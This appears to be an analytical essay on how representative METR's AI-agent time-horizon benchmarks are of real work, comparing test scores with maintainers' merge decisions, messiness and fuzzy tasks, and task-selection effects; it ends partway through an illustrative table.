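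Across the nine benchmarks, horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were between 50 and 200 minutes or more. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, though METR has large doubts about the size of this gap. OSWorld was the only benchmark of its type and had no scores for individual tasks, so METR's assumption about how steeply success falls with task length can't be checked. The nine benchmarks are also far from a survey of work. METR points out that they mostly leave out the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US.

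The table shows how a gap of this size affects a suite that mixes software and visual computer tasks. It assumes an agent with a horizon of two hours on software tasks and 2.4 minutes on visual computer tasks, a fifty-fold difference, with β = 0.86 and the same range of task lengths for both. For each mix, it gives the task length at which the agent's average success rate is 50%.

| Visual computer tasks in the suite | Measured horizon |
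|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes |
| 20% | about 71 minutes |
| 50% | about 17 minutes |
| 80% | about 4 minutes |
| All | 2.4 minutes |

The agent is the same in every row. With an even mix of software and visual tasks, its horizon is 17 minutes. That figure is wrong for both types of work, because at that length the agent succeeds on 84% of the software tasks and 16% of the visual ones.

Newer results suggest that the gap persists, now mainly on longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 solves 83.5% of a corrected version of the short OSWorld tasks. The same model fully completed 20.6% of the paper's 108 new, longer tasks, which have a median human time of about 1.6 hours. One of these is an expense claim that involves a tutorial, a reimbursement website, receipts, bank records and an email that arrives halfway through.

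If every task took the median time and β were again 0.86, the first result would imply a horizon of about 13 minutes and the second about 20. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) puts the best software horizons of 2026 above ten hours. The gap is therefore at least thirty-fold, not far below the 2025 estimate. The comparison is very rough because the software figure is for the year's best models, which may not include Claude Opus 4.8. The new tasks aren't a sample of office work either. Annotators who learned the professions from video tutorials and documentation wrote about 90% of them.

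For most other professional work, even a rough estimate isn't possible because nobody has timed people on the tasks. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) notes that most office benchmarks record the number of steps or applications but not how long people take. Expert estimates can't safely replace measured times. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), an experienced finance professional estimated an average of 12.5 hours per task, but analysts took more than 18, with individual times between 6.5 and 35 hours.

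### Does software skill carry over?

The best defence of a software-heavy suite is that software is a general tool. An agent that writes good code can fill in a thousand spreadsheet rows or extract figures from reports without using a graphical interface. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, but add that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to other fields. Several of the same researchers argued in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* that occupations share many skills, and that the small set they chose covers 71.9% of daily tasks in the occupations they considered.

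If coding skill carried over completely to other work, time horizons would be about the same everywhere, but they were clearly shorter for computer use. Some of the 2025 gap may have come from poor tools. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which a better interface could fix without making the agent any more capable. But METR found horizons just as short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure as text. By 2026, clicking was no longer the main obstacle. On the longer OSWorld tasks, agents lost track of stated constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. XLANG Lab and its collaborators say these failures weren't about basic coding, so better coding alone is unlikely to remove them.

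The defence is stronger on growth rates. METR found that time horizons for computer use were doubling about as fast as those for software, though they were roughly two years behind. This is expected if general improvements in models help with everything. But METR had data on only one type of work with short horizons, and it left open whether others would catch up or stall. It also examined Tesla's self-driving software, whose horizon took about 20 months to double.

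*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* argues that agents have done well in software because of conditions that software happens to satisfy, so software could be a special case. It cites the idea that the easier a result is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to produce it. On that view, success in software is weak evidence about a job where nobody can quickly tell good work from bad. Similarly, Epoch AI points out that anyone who had measured time horizons on chess in the early 1990s would have concluded that computers could do tasks lasting hours or days.

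The direct test is to try models on tasks from across the labour market, as an MIT team has done with O*NET and as the GDPval and Remote Labor Index benchmarks do with professional projects. Epoch AI suggests emails as a simpler check for everyday work. Most emails take far less than an hour to write, well within models' 2025 time horizons on software tasks, yet people still write them. Models can already produce a good email, but they usually lack information about the sender's schedule and preferences and the conversation the email refers to.

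## Suite tasks compared with engineers' own work

Agents lack information in software work too. Kwa and colleagues describe how a developer who maintains a package might fix a bug using knowledge that isn't in the bug report. The maintainer guesses the cause from past bugs in the package, finds the faulty code quickly because it is familiar, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR's suite mostly avoids tasks that depend on such context, so METR ran a small experiment on work that its own staff had needed to do.

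### Issues from METR's own code

The tasks came from the code METR uses to analyse its evaluation results. Kwa and colleagues chose five recent issues (written requests to fix or add something) that the models had not seen in training, and split one into two tasks because it described two unrelated pieces of work. Three 2024 models (GPT-4o, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1) attempted each of the six tasks at least five times. METR recorded how long its maintainers took on all six tasks and how long outside contractors, who also serve as its baseliners, took on four.

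The maintainers graded the solutions by hand, as if reviewing a colleague's pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). A solution scored 1 if they could merge it into the project as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework. Grading by hand let METR include issues that no automatic test could check, which SWE-bench Verified leaves out. The table gives each model's average score.

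| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that can't find a file | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Reweight runs in the error-bar calculation | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | none recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
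| Issue 10 | 20 min | none recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write simple comments in ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. On the error-bar task, the contractor worked for nearly two hours, and the maintainers still would not merge the result without changes. Contractors often didn't know the tools or techniques involved, such as DVC, a program for tracking data files. The models knew these but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase.

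The comment-writing task took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed it in all of about 30 attempts. GPT-4o averaged 0.02 over 12 attempts, which is what one score of 0.25 and eleven zeros would produce.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. With o1's 39-minute horizon and β = 0.86, the curve METR fits to its suite predicts an average success rate of about 80% from the maintainers' times on the four tasks that contractors also tried, and about 33% from the contractors' times. o1 averaged 0.43 on those tasks, doing well on the two that contractors finished fastest and scoring zero on the other two.

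Four tasks are far too few to prove this. If contractor time had nothing to do with o1's results, its two successes would still fall on the two shortest tasks one time in six. One contractor also worked on a slightly different version of the task, and all the tasks came from one team's code. The experiment does show that maintainers' times can be badly misleading, because o1 averaged 0.88, 0.85 and 0 on three tasks that each took a maintainer five minutes.

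Context also affected the grading. METR tried contractors as graders, but their scores were much less consistent than the maintainers', with correlations of 50–60% compared with 88–91%. Contractors took an average of 8 minutes to grade an attempt, and maintainers took 3.5. Easy issues were quicker to grade, but review time still matters when the maintainer could do the whole job in five minutes.

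### What a two-hour horizon means to someone who knows the code

A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that would take a skilled newcomer two hours. If newcomers always took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a maintainer would need 7 to 24 minutes for the same work.

The ratio may not hold for longer tasks, though. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, which looks more like a fixed start-up time of about 80 minutes than a fixed multiple. METR's check of SWE-bench Verified also suggests this. On the four short tasks, contractors took about eight times as long as the annotators had estimated. On two tasks estimated at one to four hours, they averaged 132 minutes, close to the two-hour midpoint METR uses for that range. This is weak evidence because the annotators were guessing.

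This distinction matters more as horizons grow. If the start-up cost is fixed at 80 minutes, a two-hour horizon corresponds to 40 minutes of a maintainer's work, and a ten-hour horizon corresponds to more than eight and a half hours. The best agents of 2026 exceed ten hours. If the multiple holds instead, a ten-hour horizon corresponds to between half an hour and two hours of a maintainer's work. The internal experiment can't show which is right because its one long task, which took a maintainer almost four hours, has no contractor time.

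For bigger projects, 80 minutes is surely too low. Kwa and colleagues note that new junior engineers often need weeks before they contribute much, and that their baseliners are probably more skilled than the average engineer, which makes tasks look shorter. The size of each effect is unknown, so there's no reliable way to convert METR's horizons into hours of an experienced employee's work.

### Issues from developers' own to-do lists

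METR's trials of AI-assisted programming come closer to engineers' ordinary work because the developers supplied the tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. They worked on 246 issues between February and June 2025, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mainly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but issues took 19% longer with it.

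Each developer listed real issues in their own project before the coin flips. About half of these issues had no formal entry in the project's records, so a researcher searching those records would have missed them. The developers submitted their changes for the usual review.

Even so, the issues left out some of the developers' usual work. Becker and colleagues asked developers to keep issues to two hours or split longer ones, and one developer said the issues were like their usual tasks but "sampled from the small end". The average issue took two hours, so some must have run well over the limit. The trial also left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. Becker and colleagues think these restrictions may have made the issues clearer and better scoped than the developers' average work.

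The developers' accounts of what AI lacked resemble METR's experience with its own code. One said that AI behaved like a new contributor and put changes in the wrong place. Another explained that the model couldn't know that a strange line had to stay for compatibility with older versions. AI also slowed developers more on the kinds of issue they had experience with, as one would expect if much of their advantage came from context. The evidence for this larger slowdown is moderate because the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

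Becker and colleagues also measured how developers spent their time while working on an issue. They labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and kept 84 hours that passed their checks. The labels separate writing code from testing and debugging, reading and searching, and managing files and software. With AI, developers spent smaller shares of their time writing code and searching for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for the AI. Because these shares cover only time spent on issues, they don't show how an engineer's week divides between issues, reviews and meetings, which a comparison with the whole job would need.

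The number of lines changed is another rough measure of the work in a task. Human solutions averaged about 17 changed lines in the part of SWE-bench Verified that METR later studied, and more than 500 in a sample of 18 issues from the developer trial. The trial's developers considered their issues smaller than usual, and SWE-bench Verified tasks seem to be smaller still. Line counts may exaggerate the difference in work, because METR chose the 18 issues partly for having tests, which add lines.

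### Passing the tests and being ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) used those 18 issues to compare automatic tests with human judgement of the same code. Fifteen came from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, both large, mature projects. The maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model, attempted each issue without seeing the tests that the human author had written.

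The agent passed all of the human author's tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on METR's suite, which, with β = 0.86, predicts a 44% success rate on tasks of 1.3 hours. METR takes the match as substantial evidence that, for the core logic of the code, these issues were no harder than suite tasks of similar length.

The staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues by hand and found that none was ready to merge. Four had passed the human author's tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core logic that the tests had not caught. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four, about a third of the time an average issue took the original maintainer. This estimate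 is rough because the staff who made it did not maintain the projects.

The agent had done useful work, but much of the job remained. METR suspected that this helps explain why developers could be slower with a model that had a one-hour horizon. For the 18 issues, maintainers' times predicted the agent's success fairly well when tests scored the work. In the internal experiment, people graded the work, and maintainers' times predicted far too much success. Some of the shortfall there may therefore come from a stricter standard instead of missing context.

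The comparison is imperfect. The 18 issues came from projects that hold discussions in public and document their code well, so an agent could find most of what it needed. METR also excluded attempts in which the agent had found the original human solution online.

METR's 2025 review left much room for doubt because it covered only 15 attempts and was done by METR's own staff. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. METR asked them to judge the pull requests as they would in their normal work, but to ignore missing tests. This favoured the AI, because missing tests had been one of the most common problems in the 2025 review.

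METR also gave the maintainers 47 human solutions that the projects had merged months or years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore have an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, maintainers' scores were 24 percentage points below the test scores. The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

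Maintainers rejected some solutions over style or project conventions, and others because the code failed to solve the problem or broke something else. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models. The maintainers also rated each solution's progress towards something they could merge, and METR repeated the comparison counting any solution rated above 80% as a success. The gap was about the same size, so it doesn't come only from maintainers rejecting nearly finished work.

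Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real pull requests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any solution that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failed solutions to 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution. The 31 were not a random sample, but correcting for the error rate they imply barely changed METR's results.

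METR then converted both sets of results into time horizons, using the SWE-bench annotators' estimates of how long each issue would take.

| Model | Released | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39 min | 2 min |
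| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 50 min | 8 min |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is roughly seven times as long when based on the tests as when based on the maintainers' decisions. METR is confident that the gap is large, but not of its exact size. Most SWE-bench issues fall within a narrow range of lengths, so a horizon of two minutes is an extrapolation beyond most of the data. METR's description of the calculation doesn't mention adjusting for the rejected human solutions, and without that adjustment the horizons based on maintainers' decisions would be too short.

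The evidence that agents improve more slowly on real work is much weaker. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, maintainers' scores rose faster than test scores. The review therefore supports the claim that agents perform at a lower level on real work, but it doesn't settle whether they also improve more slowly.

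METR also cautions against treating the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The result applies to agents that work alone and submit their first version, as they also do on the tasks in METR's suite.

### Newer models

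The newest model in METR's review dates from September 2025, and newer models have been released since. The personal blog Entropic Thoughts reanalysed the merge data and argued that language models had not improved at programming for over a year, because a constant merge rate fitted the data slightly better than a gently rising one (error scores of 0.0100 and 0.0129). Five models are too few to distinguish a plateau from slow growth, and merge rates don't capture some kinds of improvement. METR found, for example, that the share of mergeable solutions barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many more of the rejected solutions passed the tests and failed only on code quality.

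Cognition, which sells a coding agent and so has a commercial interest in the subject, released a benchmark in June 2026 that tests whether a maintainer would accept a code change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers helped build its 150 tasks, with about 40 hours of work on each. A solution passes only if it has no fault that a maintainer would consider disqualifying. Cognition said that even the most capable models of the time struggled with the benchmark.

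LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores on the 100 hardest tasks of 53.4 for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and 54.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 in October. These scores combine hidden tests with ratings of code quality, so they don't show what percentage of the changes maintainers would merge and can't be compared with METR's percentages. They suggest that the strongest models still fall well short on difficult changes when code quality counts.

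### The tasks developers kept back

Newer tools also made it harder to sample real work. In August 2025, METR began a second developer trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories (METR, 2026). The developers again chose their own issues, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI. By then many were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and more of them were unwilling to do half their work without AI.

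Some developers refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. Others submitted such tasks but didn't complete them if they were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

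Holding back a few tasks from a trial can greatly change the time saving it measures. Suppose a developer submits eight issues of five hours each, on which AI saves 10% of the time, and holds back one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The trial would measure a 10% saving, but across all nine issues AI would cut the total from 60 hours to 38, a saving of 37%.

METR's raw estimates were that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR thinks these probably understate the benefit. It believes developers were getting more out of AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Only a minority of tasks and developers seem to have dropped out, which limits the error, but the developers who left are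 likely to include those who use AI most.

Some developers also told METR that they did different kinds of work when they had agents, choosing tasks that suited the tools, so the work METR was trying to sample was itself changing. Others had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR is considering several new designs, including one that gives every developer the same fixed tasks. That would stop developers from withholding tasks, but METR would again have to decide which tasks represent developers' work.

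## Messy tasks and tasks that are hard to judge

To decide which tasks represent developers' work, METR needs to know what besides length makes a task hard for an agent. Kwa and colleagues read failed attempts for METR's 2025 paper, and agents seemed to struggle most when they got no clear feedback or had to search for information. The researchers called such tasks "messier" and built a score to test that impression.

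### The messiness score

The score counts how many of 16 yes-or-no properties a task has. METR picked properties that it thought made real tasks harder than suite tasks and that it expected to affect agents. The table lists five of them in paraphrase.

| Property | A task has it if |
|---|---|
| Dynamic environment | its surroundings change in ways that matter even when the agent does nothing |
| Limited resource | success depends on spending something the agent can't replace, such as a fixed number of guesses |
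| Irreversible mistakes | a weak practitioner would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their score in the first half of the work |
| No provided verification | the agent can't check its answer along the way without substantial extra work |
| Not purely automatic scoring | a person has to judge at least some of the results |

Two contractors and one researcher labelled the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Each property adds one point, so a limit on the number of guesses counts as much as the need for a human judge. Some properties also take a lot of guesswork to label, such as how often a weak practitioner would make a fatal mistake.

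The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper.

They then compared each HCAST task's success rate with the rate predicted from its length. Success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

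The size of the effect is not entirely clear because the paper defines the gap between actual and predicted success in two ways. The description of the messiness plot subtracts the predicted rate from the actual rate, which makes the effect 8 percentage points. Another appendix also divides the difference by the predicted rate, which would make the effect 8% of that rate. If a task's length predicts 50% success, one extra point of messiness lowers the rate to 42% under the first definition and 46% under the second. The first definition is more likely to apply because it comes with the plot.

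The suite's messier tasks also tend to be longer, and very few short tasks have high messiness scores. METR fitted success to length first and looked at messiness afterwards, so the effect of length in its fit includes some of the effect of messiness. The 8-point estimate for messiness may therefore be too low.

### A messier task that the agent found easier

Kwa and colleagues also tested the effect of messiness by making a single task messier. The original task was to find a fact in a folder of research papers, such as how many tasks the best agent completed "according to the AR report". In the messier version, they replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names like "final", and no longer told the agent which report to look in.

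| Version | Baseliners' time | o1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 minutes | 34% |
| Scrambled names | 53 minutes | 50% |

With a 39-minute horizon and β = 0.86, METR's formula predicts that o1's success rate would fall from about 60% to 43%, but it rose. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed. In the version without that phrase, o1 searched more broadly.

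This result comes from one task and only about a hundred attempts across the two versions. If the attempts were split evenly, the 16-point difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance. The change also removed a misleading clue along with the file names. Still, the example illustrates that a complication can slow people down a lot without hurting an agent's performance, which a count of complications can't show.

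### Should the messier half be the headline?

Witkin argues that METR chose the wrong result to publicise. METR says the messiness properties capture some of the differences between its tasks and hard real-world tasks. Witkin concludes that the messier half of the suite is more realistic, and that there is "a strong case" for making performance on it the main result. He says no model had a success rate above 30% on that half.

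A 30% success rate on the messier half of tasks does not fit METR's results for o3, the strongest 2025 model it tested. The model succeeded on 65% of HCAST and 40% of RE-Bench, or about 63% of the two combined. If the two halves carry equal weight, it would have needed to succeed on about 97% of the cleaner half to average 63%, which is implausible for a model with a time horizon of under two hours. METR also reports that success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025, so success on the shorter messy tasks must have reached at least 40%.

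Witkin's 30% ceiling may come from an earlier version of the plot, before METR added o3. Longer tasks would also pull down an average for the whole messier half, so part of the low figure reflects length. He is right that agents do worse on the messier tasks, but the ceiling is out of date even for the models in METR's 2025 paper.

Messier tasks are also probably not always more realistic. METR looked for ways real tasks are harder than its own, so its messiness score describes hard real work better than average work. One property it scores is whether the task requires the agent to improve itself, which few jobs involve. A programmer's routine bug fix might score 2 or 3. Kwa and colleagues scored only HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, so there is no measured average for ordinary software work to compare with 3.2.

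METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication, but its paper already contained two replies. One is that success rates improved at a similar pace in the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau in the messier half. If the messier half had a shorter horizon that grew just as fast, using it as the headline figure would lower the trend line without flattening it, and the forecasts in the 2025 paper depend mostly on the slope.

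The evidence for similar growth is reasonably good within the suite. Equal gains in percentage points can reflect unequal gains in ability, but here that would favour METR's argument. If success rose from 5% to 45% on messier tasks and from 25% to 65% on cleaner ones, both would gain 40 points, but the odds of success would grow about sixteenfold on the messier tasks and less than sixfold on the cleaner ones. The main weakness is that the comparison covers only models from 2023 to 2025, because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 scored zero on the messier half.

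The other reply is that the messiness score is partly biased against the models of the time. METR chose properties it expected to make tasks harder for agents, based on watching agents fail. Kwa and colleagues warn that the link between messiness and failure may therefore look stronger than it should, and that adjustments based on it may work less well for models released much earlier or later. A headline result based on the messier half of the tasks would have the same bias.

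### From a score of 8 to a score of 15

Neither argument covers work that scores higher for messiness than anything in the suite. A research paper scoring 9 is 5.8 points messier than the average suite task. If METR's straight line extended that far, the difference would cut a 50% success rate by 47 points, to 3%. At a score of 15, the line would give a success rate of minus 46%. Kwa and colleagues describe the line as a rough approximation, and it can't hold over that range.

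A more sensible extension treats each point of messiness as making the task longer by a constant factor. With β = 0.86, a drop in the success rate from 50% to 42% is equivalent to making the task about 1.5 times as long. Horizons would then be about 9 times shorter at a score of 9 than on the average suite task, and about 85 times shorter at a score of 15. An agent with a two-hour horizon on the average suite task would have a horizon of about 13 minutes on a paper that scores 9 and less than a minute and a half on one that scores 15. If the effect is 8% of the predicted rate instead of 8 percentage points, horizons would be about 3 and 9 times shorter.

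So the same data support anything from a threefold to an 85-fold reduction. Kwa's guess that horizons on most other software tasks lie within a factor of ten falls inside this range, but so do much larger reductions. The extension also assumes that the missing properties behave like the ones in the suite. Code scores every suite task, so none of them should need a human judge, while almost any research paper does. METR's data therefore can't be used to measure how much needing a human judge matters.

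### Why suites have few fuzzy tasks

Fuzzy tasks have an unclear goal or a result that is hard to judge, and their main feature is that they need human judgement. Messiness and fuzziness overlap only partly. A hacking challenge that allows three guesses is messy, but anyone can see whether a guess was right. Planning which product a team should build next may involve no time pressure, adversary or irreversible step, but experts could still disagree about whether the plan is good.

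Some researchers argued in 2026 that fuzzy tasks are the most important gap in time-horizon suites, and that long software work contains more of them than short work does. A ten-minute job usually has an obvious end point, while a project lasting several weeks involves deciding what to build, what to leave out and when the result is good enough. But suites need tasks that are easy to grade at every length. Suite tasks would then differ most from real tasks among long tasks, where the strongest agents' horizons now lie.

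Expert grading takes a lot of time because agents attempt each task many times. If judging an attempt takes 5% of the time the task takes, an expert needs 24 minutes to judge one attempt at an eight-hour task. Kwa and colleagues tested 16 models about eight times each on a task. Judging those 128 attempts would take about 51 hours, more than six times as long as a human baseliner would spend doing the task. The real total would be lower because clear failures take less time to judge, but code can score all 128 attempts at almost no cost.

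Fuzzy tasks are also hard to time because METR counts only successful attempts. If two experts disagree about whether a baseliner's strategy document is finished, they also disagree about how long the task took.

There are reasons to think agents handle these tasks worse than clean tasks of the same length, so leaving them out may make benchmark results misleading. AI developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its answer passes an automatic check. In its January note, METR points out that any task that code can grade can also be used for this training. It is therefore hard to make gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance. Agents also benefit while doing a gradable task, because they can test a solution, see what fails and try again.

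The 2025 failures fit this explanation. Two of the tasks that agents found hardest for their length involved guessing a hidden function when testing each guess took substantial resources. Of 32 failed attempts by o1, Kwa and colleagues attributed 16 to giving up too early, which often meant submitting an answer without checking it. Human grading is also consistent with it. In METR's review, code passed its tests but was not ready to merge, although the issues had fairly clear goals.

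Long tasks arguably test fuzzy skills even when code scores the final result. An agent with a week-long research goal has to set priorities, manage its resources and decide which results to trust, and bad decisions will lower its score. Benchmarks with longer tasks should close part of the gap with real work, but they still wouldn't cover work with no checkable result at the end, such as a strategy document or exploratory research.

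### Is length enough?

The argument about fuzzy tasks depends on the assumption, behind every time horizon, that a task's length captures what makes it difficult. Statisticians would call length "sufficient" if, once they knew it, no other feature of the task improved their prediction of success. A given agent would then have the same success rate on a clean two-hour task as on a fuzzy one, so it wouldn't matter if METR chose the convenient tasks.

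The test adds a term to METR's formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t) + γx)

Here x is another feature of the task, such as its messiness score or an indicator that is 1 for a fuzzy task and 0 for a clean one. Length is sufficient only if γ is zero for every such feature.

If it isn't, the share of fuzzy tasks in a suite affects the measured horizon, just as the share of visual computer tasks does.

METR's cross-domain study includes a weaker check. METR drops a benchmark from the main analysis if doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half the models. This removes benchmarks where length has little effect on failure, but it doesn't test whether other factors also affect it.

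In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) acknowledges that its tasks differ in topic and messiness as well as length. The kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length therefore affect the result, often by a factor of two in either direction.

The messiness result is direct evidence against sufficiency, since γ was clearly below zero for the 2025 models. As another sign, Kwa and colleagues found that the gaps between actual success and the success predicted from task length had an average correlation of 0.38 between models, so tasks that were unexpectedly hard for one model tended to be unexpectedly hard for others too.

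But errors in the human times could produce both results. METR's recorded times are probably too short for long tasks, which are also the messier ones in the suite, so every model would do worse on those tasks than the recorded times predict.

### Predicting success from other features

Other researchers have predicted agents' success without using human time. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) analysed 45,769 issues from 1,553 software projects. One agent, running the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted each issue an average of 4.8 times. It solved about half the issues on every attempt, about a third on none, and the remaining 18% on some.

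The researchers described each issue with 54 features of the reference solution, the project's code, and the wording of the request. They trained statistical models on 80% of the issues and tested them on the rest. The best models explained about 41% of the variation in success rates. Given one issue that the agent had solved at least once and one it had never solved, these models ranked the two correctly about 86% of the time.

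| Features used | Variation in success explained |
|---|---|
| Reference solution only | 37.5% |
| Project only | 35.0% |
| Wording of the request only | 2.5% |
| All three | 40.6% |

The most informative features were how many lines the solution deletes, how many separate places it edits, and how far apart those places are. Issues with scattered edits in large projects were the hardest.

These results don't show whether length is sufficient, because the data don't include how long the tasks take people. A scattered edit in a large project probably takes a person longer too, so the features may partly reflect length. The project figures may also be too high, because issues from the same project could appear in both the training and the test data. The statistical models could then learn each project's usual success rate instead of a general rule about size. All the attempts came from one agent,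 and Al-Haque and Johnson caution that an agent that searches code differently might struggle with different issues.

The study's wording features measure grammar, such as the number of pronouns per sentence and the length of chains joined by "and", so their weak effect doesn't necessarily contradict the argument about fuzzy tasks. A request can be grammatically simple and still leave the goal open, as "make the dashboard better" does. Wording also mattered more for issues of middling difficulty. At least one wording feature was among the five most influential features for 70% of those issues, compared with 7% of the hardest. Automatic tests decided every result, so the data contain few, if any, tasks whose outcome is hard to judge.

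A 2026 analysis of METR's own tasks looked for the features more directly. GPT-5.4 labeled HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on about 25 yes-or-no properties, such as whether the agent can check its score with little effort and whether the task needs new ideas. The analyst then compared these labels with how far the success rates of four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, were above or below the rates predicted from their time horizons.

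Almost none of the labels helped predict how hard a task was for agents, given its length. Tasks that an agent could solve by combining known approaches were slightly easier than their length suggests, but the effect was barely significant on one of three measures. The analyst still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of software task than others, and suspects that the labels were too crude and METR's tasks too similar to show the difference.

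The contrast with the 2025 messiness result is consistent with METR's warning that its properties might predict less well for later models, but it could equally arise because GPT-5.4's labels are worse than people's. Either way, a suite that code can score entirely offers little chance to detect the effect of needing a human judge.

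## How the choice of tasks changes the relation between length and success

Many features, such as the need for a human judge, can make a task harder for an agent than its length suggests. They all affect a time horizon by changing the length–success curve, which plots an agent's success rate against task length. If a suite has fewer of these features than real work does, the curve is too high. If the gap is larger at some lengths than at others, its slope is also wrong.

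### Tasks that models can't do yet

Benchmark developers have a strong reason to choose hard tasks, because a test that every model passes can't tell models apart. Some developers try candidate problems on the best current models and keep the ones those models fail. Kwa and colleagues cite HellaSwag, a 2019 test of finishing a passage of text, and Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of very difficult questions. They object that this filtering biases the comparison between models and people.

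HCAST supplies most of METR's tasks. According to Kwa and colleagues, its designers intended most of the tasks to be realistic and did not try to make them as hard as possible for professionals or AI systems. Kwa was more guarded in METR's January note, where he wrote that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but he acknowledged that selection bias is possible.

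A model can fail a task because the task is long or because it is unusually hard for its length. METR's curve shows the success rate among tasks of each length. If METR adds 20-hour tasks because models now reliably solve the two-hour ones, and picks them without regard to whether models could solve them, the curve gains data at the long end and stays accurate. If METR picks the 20-hour tasks that models fail most often, the curve is too low at 20 hours.

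The evidence points more towards selection by length. METR's call for tasks set a minimum length and asked for work that suits language-model agents, which would make tasks easier for their length. METR wrote the short SWAA questions before trying any of them on a model. For the longer tasks, the evidence is mostly METR's own description of its aims, and it is unclear whether "can't do yet" in Kwa's sentence refers to length or to difficulty in general.

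### One agent and several suites

An invented example shows how the mix of tasks can change a time horizon. Suppose an agent's success depends only on a task's length and on whether the task is clean or messy. The agent succeeds on 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of clean tasks that take 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours, and on 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of messy tasks of the same lengths. Suppose also that half of real work at every length is clean and half is messy.

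| Tasks | 15 min | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
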